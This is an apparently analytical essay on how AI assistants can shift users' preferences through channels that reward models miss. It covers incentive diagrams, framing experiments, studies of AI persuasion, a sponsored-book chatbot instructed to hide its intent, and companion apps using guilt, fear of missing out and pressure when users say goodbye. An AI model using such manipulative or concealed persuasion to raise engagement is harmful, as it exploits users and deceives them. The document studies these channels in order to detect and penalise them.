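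Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved the criterion that Farquhar and colleagues later used, which looks for a directed path, or chain of arrows, from the decision through a variable X to the reward. To define the incentive to control X, they imagine that X alone responds as if the system had made some other decision d, while everything else stays as it was. Write X_d for the value X would then take, U for the total reward, and o for what the system observes. The system has an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy,

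E[U with X set to X_d | o] ≠ E[U | o]

for some d. In their recommender example, posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect clicks. The user's influenced opinions lie on a path to the reward. The opinions the user held beforehand do not, because no post can change them. Everitt and colleagues suggest that such a recommender might show posts that stir strong emotions, since an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

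The path has to include the arrow from the decision. An earlier definition required only that changing X would help the system. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would then always have an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if it had no way to cause this. Likewise, a wet weekend may keep people indoors and chatting, but an assistant has no incentive to control the weather.

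A path means only that an incentive is possible for some strengths of the arrows. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't compare the strength of different incentives, so a path is a reason to measure the incentive. The absence of a path proves that there is no incentive, provided that the diagram has all the right arrows. Suppose a designer forgets the arrow from the hour of a notification to the user's mood, and no other arrow leads to mood. The theorem then validly proves that the assistant has no incentive to affect mood in the diagram, but the proof doesn't apply to the real product. Everitt and colleagues reply that causal relationships often follow directly from design choices. That is true of the arrows into the reward, since a company knows what it counts, but much less true of the arrows that describe a user's psychology.

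### A diagram for an assistant with memory and notifications

Imagine an assistant on a phone that stores facts about its user and may send one notification a day. Its reward is a thumbs-up, plus a bonus if the user returns within a week. Its penalty comes from a model that takes in the topic and stance of each message. The assistant makes many decisions, but the criterion still applies if we treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision. The main paths to the reward are:

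- policy → topic and stance → beliefs and tastes → thumbs-up and return
- policy → wording, order and tone → beliefs and mood → thumbs-up and return
- policy → hour of the notification → mood in which the user reads it → return
- policy → stored facts and when they come up → reliance → return
- policy → advice about other people → what those people do → the user's mood → return
- policy → advice about spare time → evenings spent elsewhere → time left for the assistant → return

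The penalty accounts for influence only through topic and stance. The seven arrows to mark as missing are those to the predicted shift from the wording, the hour, the user's mood, the stored facts, the user's reliance, the reactions of contacts and the evenings the user spends elsewhere.

The assistant can also affect a user through other people, and part of that effect happens outside the logs. If the assistant drafts a harsh message to the user's sister, and the resulting quarrel brings the user back for more advice, the company sees only a returning user. The return still raises the reward, so training can strengthen the habit of drafting harsh messages without anyone having a record of the quarrel.

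Removing a mood variable from the assistant's inputs would not close the path through mood, because the assistant could infer mood from curt replies or messages sent at three in the morning, much as the calorie app in the 2019 paper partly infers physical activity from the step count. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that diagrams are also poor at showing causal relationships that change over time. Reliance may have little effect on whether a new user returns but a large effect after a year, so it is worth drawing one diagram for new users and another for users after a year.

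### Three kinds of omission

The missing arrows have three causes, and each needs a different repair.

Framing and timing are not recorded as actions. The transcript contains the words of a message, but no variable marks whether it stressed gains or losses. A timestamp records when a notification went out, but not which other hours the scheduler could have chosen. The company can fix this within its own systems by labeling the framing, logging the options and the probability of choosing each, varying framing and timing at random, and adding both to the model's inputs.

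Emotional state and reliance are unmodelled mediators, meaning variables that carry an effect from the system's action to the outcome. A model with a full record of actions can sometimes predict outcomes without them. If warm messages lift people's moods and good moods lead to purchases, a model trained on messages and purchases can learn the overall effect without a variable for mood. Its predictions can fail, however, when the same message has different effects in different moods and a new policy changes how often people are in each. Omitting a mediator is also a problem when the mediator is itself the harm. Someone who can no longer choose a film without asking the assistant may like the same films as a year ago, so a penalty on changes in taste would be zero. Fixing these problems requires measuring the user's state, through surveys or behaviour, and including it in both the model and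 the penalty. Farquhar and colleagues warn that psychological states such as beliefs can be hard to observe.

The company's data does not cover the assistant's effects on other people or on the user's life away from the platform. The company may know exactly what the assistant advised but have no record of what followed, and more chat logs would not help. Designers have to collect that data elsewhere, for example by asking users and, with consent, their contacts. Where they can't, they may have to restrict what the assistant does, for instance by having it offer a calmer draft alongside any angry message.

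The list should start with unrecorded actions, because nobody can attribute a change in a user's mood to an assistant's tone without knowing which tone the assistant used.

### The inventory for one assistant

This is the inventory for the imaginary phone assistant. "In part" means the system captures some aspect of the choice, such as the topic of a suggestion but not its prominence.

| The assistant's choice | How it can raise the reward | In the logs? | In the model? | In the penalty? | What is missing |
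|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and stance of a reply | Moves tastes towards what the assistant serves well | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Wording and order | Makes the same option look better | As raw text | No | No | Recorded action |
| Warmth and flattery | Lifts the mood before the user rates the reply | As raw text | No | No | Recorded action, mediator (mood) |
| Length and closing question | Keeps the conversation going | Yes | No | No | Model input |
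| Hour of the notification | Reaches the user when tired or lonely | Time only | No | No | Recorded action, mediator (mood) |
| Stored facts it brings up | Makes the assistant harder to replace | In part | No | No | Recorded action, mediator (reliance) |
| Suggested next question | Steers towards subjects that people return to | Yes | In part | In part | Recorded action (prominence) |
| Invitations to confide | Makes the assistant the first place to turn | As raw text | No | No | Mediator (reliance) |
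| Drafts of messages to other people | Their reactions bring the user back | Draft only | No | No | Outcome (other people) |
| Advice on spare time | Leaves more evenings for chatting | Advice only | In part | In part | Outcome (life elsewhere) |

The penalty fully covers one row in ten. Some of the gaps are easy to fix. For example, the logs already contain the length of each reply, so someone only has to pass it to the model. Only experiments on each channel can show whether the penalty is the right size where its column has a "yes", and whether the channel matters much where the cell is empty.

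### Checking the list against the law

Lists written for other purposes are a useful check because the people who wrote them had different concerns. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, for example, bans certain AI practices. Point (1)(a), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. For the ban to apply, people must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Point (1)(b), as EPR summarises it, bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's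 *Prohibited AI practices*, and the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on them two days later.

The law would add several things to the imaginary company's list. Point (a) includes harm to "another person or group of persons", which supports keeping the rows on contacts. Point (b) suggests checking every row separately for children, disabled people and people short of money. The word "effect" matters most, because the ban on manipulative techniques applies even without any intention to manipulate, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The diagram's test for control is narrower, since it counts only outcomes on a path from the system's decision to its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that these are also the only outcomes a system can intentionally cause. A brisk tone that upsets anxious users may earn the assistant nothing,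 so the diagram's test would miss it, but it could still do harm. The inventory should therefore also have rows for side effects that bring no reward.

However, Article 5 would leave out a lot if used as a list of channels. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the guidelines divide each ban into conditions that must all hold. A slow change of taste that involves no identifiable decision and no significant harm therefore falls outside the bans, though it is exactly what a preference penalty is for. Growing reliance may fall outside for the same reason. Point (b) does not include bereavement or loneliness among its vulnerabilities, although an assistant's influence may be greatest when a user is bereaved or lonely.

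In its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the European Commission expects the provider of a general-purpose chatbot that might manipulate people to take proportionate measures against reasonably foreseeable behaviour before release, such as safe design, technical safeguards and user control. Listing the ways the chatbot can affect users would be a sensible way to establish what the provider could foresee. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a company that plans to try out persuasive framings on its customers should take legal advice first.

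### Checking it against a taxonomy of tactics

Researchers have also classified manipulative messages. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) uses Shen and colleagues' PUPPET taxonomy of 17 tactics, such as flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority, and groups them by whether they put emotional, cognitive or social pressure on the user. The paper's interface labels the tactics in a chatbot's replies, highlights the relevant wording and explains what hidden aim it might serve. In an experiment, 488 people used a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the interface's disclosures moved 78 per cent less towards that objective than those who did not. The interface also disclosed the chatbot's hidden incentives, so the reduction can't be attributed to the labels alone.

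For the phone assistant, the taxonomy would split the single row on wording into many narrower ones, and an auditor could check a sample of transcripts for each tactic. This could be useful even when nobody has asked the assistant to manipulate users. The paper cites studies in which models told only to be persuasive used flattery, emotional appeals and false authority.

A label can only be attached to a passage of text, so it can't mark when a notification arrived, a drawback the assistant left out, or what the user's sister did with the message. Labels would also tend to miss influence through ordinary helpfulness. Remembering that a user's mother is ill is kind, but it may also be why the user stops calling a friend. Shi and colleagues' classification partly fills this gap with its category for prolonged use. Detecting a tactic also doesn't measure its effect, since Shen and colleagues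 found that existing detection methods did not track how far people's beliefs moved.

### Why the list is never finished

No one can prove such a list complete. Farquhar and colleagues list choosing the variables as one obstacle to using their method, because in real settings it is unclear "how to carve up reality". A designer who has one variable called "tone" will not notice that two kinds of warmth work differently. Nor can the designer tell from the diagram that an arrow is missing. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention that someone showed the right sequence of moves could make *Super Mario* run arbitrary code. A diagram based on the designers' understanding of the game would have had no arrow from a player's moves to the program itself.

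Some influences may also appear only when several choices act together, and ten choices make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Others may appear only over many weeks. Smith and colleagues point to evidence that small manipulative cues can build up over repeated exchanges.

One sign that the list may be incomplete is a gain in reward that the listed choices can't explain. Suppose a new version raises the share of users who return each week from 60 to 64 per cent, and undoing every listed change lowers it by only one point. The other three points may come from better answers or fewer crashes, but they may also come from an unlisted channel. Another sign is a model that fits the old logs well but underestimates the change in users after each update, since ordinary noise would produce errors in both directions.

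Users may also notice pressure before designers do. In Smith and colleagues' preliminary interviews, one participant felt that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The participant was right, since that chatbot had instructions to manipulate. Similar complaints about an ordinary assistant are weaker evidence, but they are worth reading alongside the transcripts to see which row of the inventory, if any, would explain them. New features can also require new rows before release. A voice, for example, needs one each for pace, pauses and intonation.

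## Measuring the effect of framing

Framing changes how a choice is presented without changing the facts or the options. A model that records only topic and stance predicts that framing has no effect, which designers can test with a randomised experiment.

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known example. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that experts expected a disease to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. Another group of 155 chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a gamble with a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per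 cent chose the certain programme, although it has the same outcome as the one that saves 200. They explain the 50-point gap by people's tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Grouping choices differently can have an even larger effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. In total, 73 per cent took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, while 3 per cent did the opposite. The popular pair adds up to a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair is better in every case, with the same chances of winning $250 and losing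 $750. When 86 other people were shown the combined amounts, all of them chose the better pair. An assistant that discusses a user's savings in one message and their loan in the next could lead them into the same kind of mistake without saying anything false or slanted.

### Setting up the experiment

The experiment holds the claims fixed and varies only their presentation:

1. List the claims that every version must contain. For a savings account, these might be the interest rate, the notice period and the fee for early withdrawal.
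2. Write versions that contain those claims and no others, and that differ in one respect, such as the order, or whether the fee appears as a cost of leaving early or as money saved by staying.
3. Ask each person how much they favour the account, from 0 to 100, then assign them a version at random. Show a further group nothing about the account.
4. Repeat the question or record what the person chooses, and ask again after a month.
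5. Run every version through the preference-dynamics model and compare the difference it predicts with the difference between the groups.

Let Y₀ be a person's first rating and Y₁ the second, and let F be 1 for people who saw the second version and 0 for people who saw the first. The designer fits

Y₁ = a + bY₀ + τF + error

and the estimate of τ is the effect of the framing. If the model predicts a difference of m between the versions, τ − m is the influence that the penalty misses. For a model that turns both versions into the same vector, m is zero and the penalty misses all of τ. An estimate near zero doesn't prove that the framing is harmless, because a version that pushes anxious users one way and confident users the other can average out to nothing. Designers should therefore decide in advance which groups of users to analyse separately.

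The group that saw nothing controls for changes in ratings that can come from being asked about a subject twice. It also prevents the cancellation described earlier, in which a comparison group that sees the same framing hides the framing's effect.

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d points at the usual 5 per cent significance level, these experiments need about 16s²/d² people per group, where s is the standard deviation of the second rating after allowing for the first. If s is 20, detecting an effect of two points takes 1,600 people per group, and detecting half a point takes 25,600.

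Conversation makes the first two steps harder, because the assistant responds to what the user writes and researchers can't fix its claims in advance. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan chat with an AI that argued for healthier eating. In some conditions, a second AI joined as a fellow listener. People's attitudes changed more when the second AI was persuaded halfway through, and most when it had also made small talk with them beforehand. A second AI that stayed unconvinced limited attitude change. The persuading AI had the same instructions throughout, so the listener's agreement probably explains most of the difference. But a language model wrote every message during the chat, so the groups did not read identical arguments.

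Study designers can keep the claims the same across framings by scripting the persuader's lines, though this makes the conversation stilted. They can also code the claims afterwards and adjust for them, but this is weaker evidence because an assistant's claims depend partly on how the user reacted to its framing.

### Checking that the claims are the same

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from 668,823 messages. A version of the model with web search then rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 of the messages by hand. Hackenburg and colleagues report correlations between the human and automated results of 0.87 for claim counts and 0.84 for accuracy ratings.

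A high correlation means the automated method ranks messages much as people do. The correlation would be just as high if the model found twice as many claims as the fact-checkers in every message, so checking the actual number requires comparing the counts directly.

Two messages can each make five claims and have none in common, so equal counts don't show that the content is the same either. To check the content, a coder who doesn't know which version is which can list the claims in both, cross off the matching pairs and see what is left. The pushier savings-account message described earlier would fail this test because it adds claims about other people's accounts and about the rate not lasting.

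A strict coder might even question the disease problem, since "200 people will be saved" leaves the reader to work out what happens to the other 400. For a purer test, a designer could state both numbers in both versions and change only their order.

### Political conversations with 76,977 people

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Except for those in the control groups and a few comparison groups, participants talked with one of 19 language models, whose task was to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the effect is how much the average final rating differed from that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

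The table shows the gain from several changes to how the models argued. People were randomly assigned to versions, so topic and stance were the same on average with and without each change. A model of preference change with only topic and stance as inputs would therefore predict no gain in any row.

| What changed | Shift without the change (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.94 |
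| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.60 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 8.34 | 2.29 |
| Sending the reply that a trained scorer rated most persuasive, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Sending the reply that a trained scorer rated most persuasive, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 | 0.43 |

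Conversation was about 50 per cent more persuasive than a written message. The paper reports gains of 41 and 52 per cent, although 2.94 is nearer 48 per cent of 6.1. The comparison doesn't isolate framing, because seven turns of conversation leave room for more claims and for answers to the person's objections.

In each conversation, the model followed one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. The instruction to give facts and evidence persuaded people most. Two techniques that campaigners use were less persuasive than a plain instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's core values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may work better for human persuaders, for instance if people see an AI as less empathic.

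Personalisation had little effect. The researchers tried giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations that included such details, and using those details to choose among replies. None of these methods added more than one point. This somewhat eases the worry that an assistant will find the argument each person is most vulnerable to, but the models had only a few facts about each person, far fewer than an assistant with months of stored conversations would have.

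Across the eight sets of instructions, the number of claims in a conversation had a correlation of 0.77 with its persuasive effect, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The 95 per cent interval for the correlation is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because there were so few sets of instructions to compare. The researchers also predicted how many claims every condition in the experiments would produce. These predictions explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion overall, and 75 per cent among models trained by commercial developers.

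The more persuasive conditions also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to give facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, against 78 per cent under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figure fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. But false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling one model to invent information made more of its claims inaccurate without making it significantly more persuasive. Filtering out false claims would be worthwhile, but it would probably leave most of the influence in place.

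A month later, the researchers again asked people who had talked with GPT-4o for their opinions, and between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained. A penalty based on ratings taken straight after a conversation would therefore overstate the lasting change by a factor of roughly two and a half.

### Slowing the model down

Another experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), varied the length and speed of an AI's messages. It compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to prepare and had helped choose the issues. The AI models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

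The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points. It then did no better than debaters who had spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much people had learned dropped by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as ratings of how well their partner understood them.

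The restriction did not change the issues or the positions, so a model of topic and stance would have predicted no change in persuasion, while a model that counted claims would have predicted a drop. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when the researchers included both in the same analysis. The total number of claims also predicted it better than the number of accurate claims.

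The researchers can't tell why the number of claims matters. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that works on a given person, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, much of the effect comes from the number itself and would persist even if the individual claims were weak. An experiment could test this by giving some people five strong claims and others the same five mixed with fifteen weak ones.

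### What a model of claims would record

Much of the measured influence ran through the claims in each message, which a content model could include. Designers could add the number of claims to the model's inputs or, better, a list of the claims themselves. This would take little work, since a language model can do the counting. But a penalty that rose with every claim would also discourage an assistant from listing all the side effects of a medicine to someone who had asked about them. Recording the claims lets the model predict the change in belief correctly, but designers still have to decide whether to prevent that change. A baseline that allows for accurate information would reduce the conflict between limiting influence and informing people.

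The number of claims doesn't explain the whole effect. In the second-to-last pair of rows in the table, for example, choosing the reply that a trained scorer preferred added 2.32 points to the open models' effect but only 1.15 claims to each conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15 per cent of the gain. The figure of 0.30 comes from comparing different instructions, so it may not apply exactly here, but it leaves most of the gain unexplained. The rest probably came from which claims the scorer favoured and how the model put them. Training on users' approval could unintentionally select replies in a similar way.

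A designer can measure how much of the framing effect is left by fitting three models to the same experiment. The first uses topic and stance, the second adds the claims, and the third also adds which wording each person saw. If the second model predicts people's final ratings as well as the third, recording claims is enough for that set of framings. If the third does better, the penalty needs a variable for the wording.

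### Recommending books for a sponsor

Unlike the political experiments, which measured opinions, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured choices. The researchers had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book to receive from a real Kindle catalogue. They randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored without telling the readers, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored title about 20 per cent of the time.

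| How people shopped | Picked a sponsored title | Accuracy in spotting promoted titles |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored titles near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored titles first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
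| Persuading chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Accuracy is the share of the titles a person named as promoted that really were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

The neutral and persuading chatbots had the same interface and showed books in the same kind of carousel. A model that represents each book by a fixed vector and its position would predict about the same rate for both, but the rates differed by 34 percentage points. This difference is the strongest evidence here against content-only models like those recommenders use. It is weaker evidence about framing in the strict sense, because the persuading chatbot could make new claims about the books.

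The labels and warning reduced the rate by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With about 400 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely. When instructed to hide its intent, the chatbot beat neutral placement by about 14 points instead of 34, so it lost about 60 per cent of its effect, but the remaining effect was still substantial. Only 14.6 per cent of the people who used it reported noticing any bias. User complaints are therefore a poor substitute for a randomised comparison, especially when the system may be hiding its intent.

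Salvi and colleagues also offered people a dollar in place of the book. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. When the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored, about five percentage points more of those who had talked to a persuading chatbot gave theirs up. The researchers conclude that the chatbots created real conviction. But most people in every condition preferred a dollar, so the choice of book can't have mattered much to them. People may be harder to steer in choices that matter more, such as choosing a mortgage.

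### From paid surveys to ordinary use

All of these experiments used paid participants. For the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost the same results after weighting the sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education. They were less sure that people would keep up long, demanding political discussions with an AI without pay.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues share this doubt about their own results. Their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. They think this would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that people who would never sign up may respond differently. How often people encounter persuasion may matter more than how persuasive each encounter is. The conversations were in text and between strangers, so the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders the listener already knows and trusts.

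The researchers did find an effect on behaviour. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers. The donations were real but small, and they don't assume the result would hold for a large gift or a vote.

When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI's nor the human persuaders' effect on donations was still detectable after about four and a half months.

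For a penalty on preference change, this fading is reassuring about any single conversation, but it gives little guidance about an assistant that someone uses every day. The researchers leave repeated conversation to future work because nobody has established whether regular use would sustain the effect or add to it. Designers should therefore treat the result of a one-off experiment as a measure of one conversation, and repeat the same framing over several weeks before they put a yearly figure into the model.

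## Measuring the effect of timing and emotional state

The framing experiments varied a message's wording but not when it arrived. The same words can affect a reader differently at noon and at one in the morning, largely because the reader is in a different state. Timing and mood are therefore best treated together, and a preference-dynamics model that includes neither predicts the same shift at both times.

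Suppose a notification about a paid subscription raises calm users' ratings of the subscription by 1 point out of 100 and low-spirited users' ratings by 5. If 10 per cent of users are in low spirits at noon and 60 per cent at one in the morning, the average effect is 1.4 points at noon and 3.4 at night. A model fitted to noon logs predicts 1.4 for both. Adding the hour to the model corrects this error only if the scheduler doesn't select users by mood. If it learned to notify only low-spirited users, their ratings would rise by 5 points at any hour, but the model would still predict 1.4 at noon.

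Mood in this example is a moderator, meaning it changes how much effect a message has. It can also be a mediator if the assistant changes the user's mood. Designers need to measure both how a message's effect depends on mood and how the assistant's messages change mood.

### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, and many of them earn more the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user says goodbye. They first searched three sets of conversations for 60 common parting phrases. People said goodbye in 23.2 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5 per cent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing app. The rate was 11.8 per cent in 2,198 conversations from an earlier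 experiment, in which people talked to a GPT-4 companion daily for a week. The rate passed 50 per cent in the longest conversations, so the heaviest users are the most likely to announce that they are leaving.

The researchers then audited six of the most downloaded companion apps, collecting 200 replies to a goodbye from each. GPT-4o played the user in all 1,200 conversations, chatting for four exchanges and then sending a stock farewell. Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics. Some replies used more than one, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100 per cent.

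| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that the user's leaving will hurt it | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user to answer a question | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will get by staying | 15.5% |
| Restraint | Writes as if the user needed its permission to leave | 13.4% |
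| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% |

On average, 37.4 per cent of the replies from five of the apps used at least one tactic. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The average excludes the sixth app, Flourish, which used none, and including it would lower the figure to 31 per cent. The first version of the paper gave 43 per cent, and the closing discussion of the latest version still says "nearly half", but 37 per cent is the figure to use. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, a notice for a talk that De Freitas gave in August 2026, gives the figure as "over one-third".

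De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps' tactics come from training, developers' instructions or some side effect of fine-tuning. The variation between apps suggests that companies can avoid them. The findings may also matter beyond companion apps, since people use general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support, as *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out.

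### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with US adults to test whether the tactics work. They report 3,300 participants in the abstract, but the final samples total 3,458. In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The app then told them to send a farewell, and Jessie replied either neutrally or with a line modelled on one of five tactics from the audit. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people only read a short exchange with a fictional company's chatbot and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

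| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply. The reported rise of up to 14 times in engagement after the goodbye refers to messages sent after the fear-of-missing-out line, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The increase of 3.37 messages is about 14 times the neutral group's 0.23. The ratio is so large because people who got a neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote again. In absolute terms, the line added three or four short messages and 82 seconds.

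Participants rated their anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment at the moment of Jessie's reply, and the researchers tested which of these explained why people stayed in the conversation. Curiosity explained the effect of the fear-of-missing-out line. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending quick retorts. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. People restated that they wanted to leave in 75.4 per cent of 250 conversations in which they wrote back, and replied politely in 42.8 per cent. One participant reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

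The evidence on these emotions is weaker than the evidence on staying. Only the replies were randomised, and participants recalled their feelings after the conversation had ended. Curiosity and enjoyment were also closely correlated across individuals (0.74). But a further experiment with 1,160 people found the same pattern. After a five-minute chat, the fear-of-missing-out line raised curiosity from about 50 to 68 points out of 100 and left enjoyment almost unchanged. It worked just as well after fifteen minutes, so it doesn't seem to need a long acquaintance.

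The abstract says that the tactics that extend use also make people more likely to quit, but the table supports this for only three of the five. Restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond raised the intention to quit. Premature exit and fear of missing out did not measurably raise it, although readers rated both as more manipulative than the neutral reply. One of these two held people longest, so a company that trained for time spent while watching for cancellations would keep it. Readers reported their intentions after a single exchange, however, and a user who met the same trick every evening might tire of it. The notice for the 2026 talk adds that people are less likely to stay out of curiosity when they see manipulative intent behind the message.

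The study measured engagement, not lasting changes in what people want, which is its main limit for a designer. An extra minute and a half of chat is no evidence that anyone's preferences moved. The result does show how the channel can earn reward without any penalty. None of the lines takes a position on anything, so a model of topic and stance would predict no shift from any of them, yet the time spent differed sixfold. De Freitas and colleagues say the tactics fit the EU AI Act's description of manipulative techniques, but the Act's ban also requires significant harm, and 82 seconds of extra chat would hardly qualify.

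The experiments also varied the wording of the message but not its timing, so they don't show how much the goodbye itself contributed. Participants were leaving because the app had told them to, which may differ from leaving because they wanted to go to bed. To isolate the effect of timing, a designer could send the line "I want to tell you one more thing" either halfway through a chat or right after a goodbye, and compare it with a neutral line sent at the same point. If the line brought one more message than the neutral line halfway through and three more after the goodbye, the timing would account for two of those three.

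### The Facebook experiment

In the largest experiment on whether a platform can change its users' moods, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) altered the Facebook News Feeds (streams of friends' posts) of 689,003 people for one week in January 2012. Some users' feeds left out between 10 and 90 per cent of posts that contained a positive word, and others' left out between 10 and 90 per cent of posts that contained a negative word. Each group had its own comparison group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in users' own posts, which totalled more than 122 million words.

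| Change to the feed | Positive words written | Negative words written |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 |
| Fewer negative posts | +0.06 | −0.07 |

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one positive word fewer in every thousand. The largest of these effects is about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Kramer and colleagues reply that moods are hard to shift, that they had changed the feed only slightly, and that at Facebook's size in early 2013 even the smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. People shown fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words, while those shown fewer negative posts wrote 0.3 per cent fewer. A system rewarded for how much users post could therefore earn more reward by adjusting the emotional tone of their feeds.

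The dispute over the study concerned consent and ethics review. For consent, Kramer and colleagues had relied on the data policy that every user accepts when opening an account. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules on research with human subjects, but that its practices may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. Cornell University's ethics board had not reviewed the work as human research, because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. The psychologist Yarkoni's *In defense of Facebook* called the anger misplaced. According to *Emotional Contagion*, part of the online social research book *Bit by Bit*, the criticism may have helped to bring about an ethical review process at Facebook, but some people argue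 that companies still run such experiments and have only stopped talking about them.

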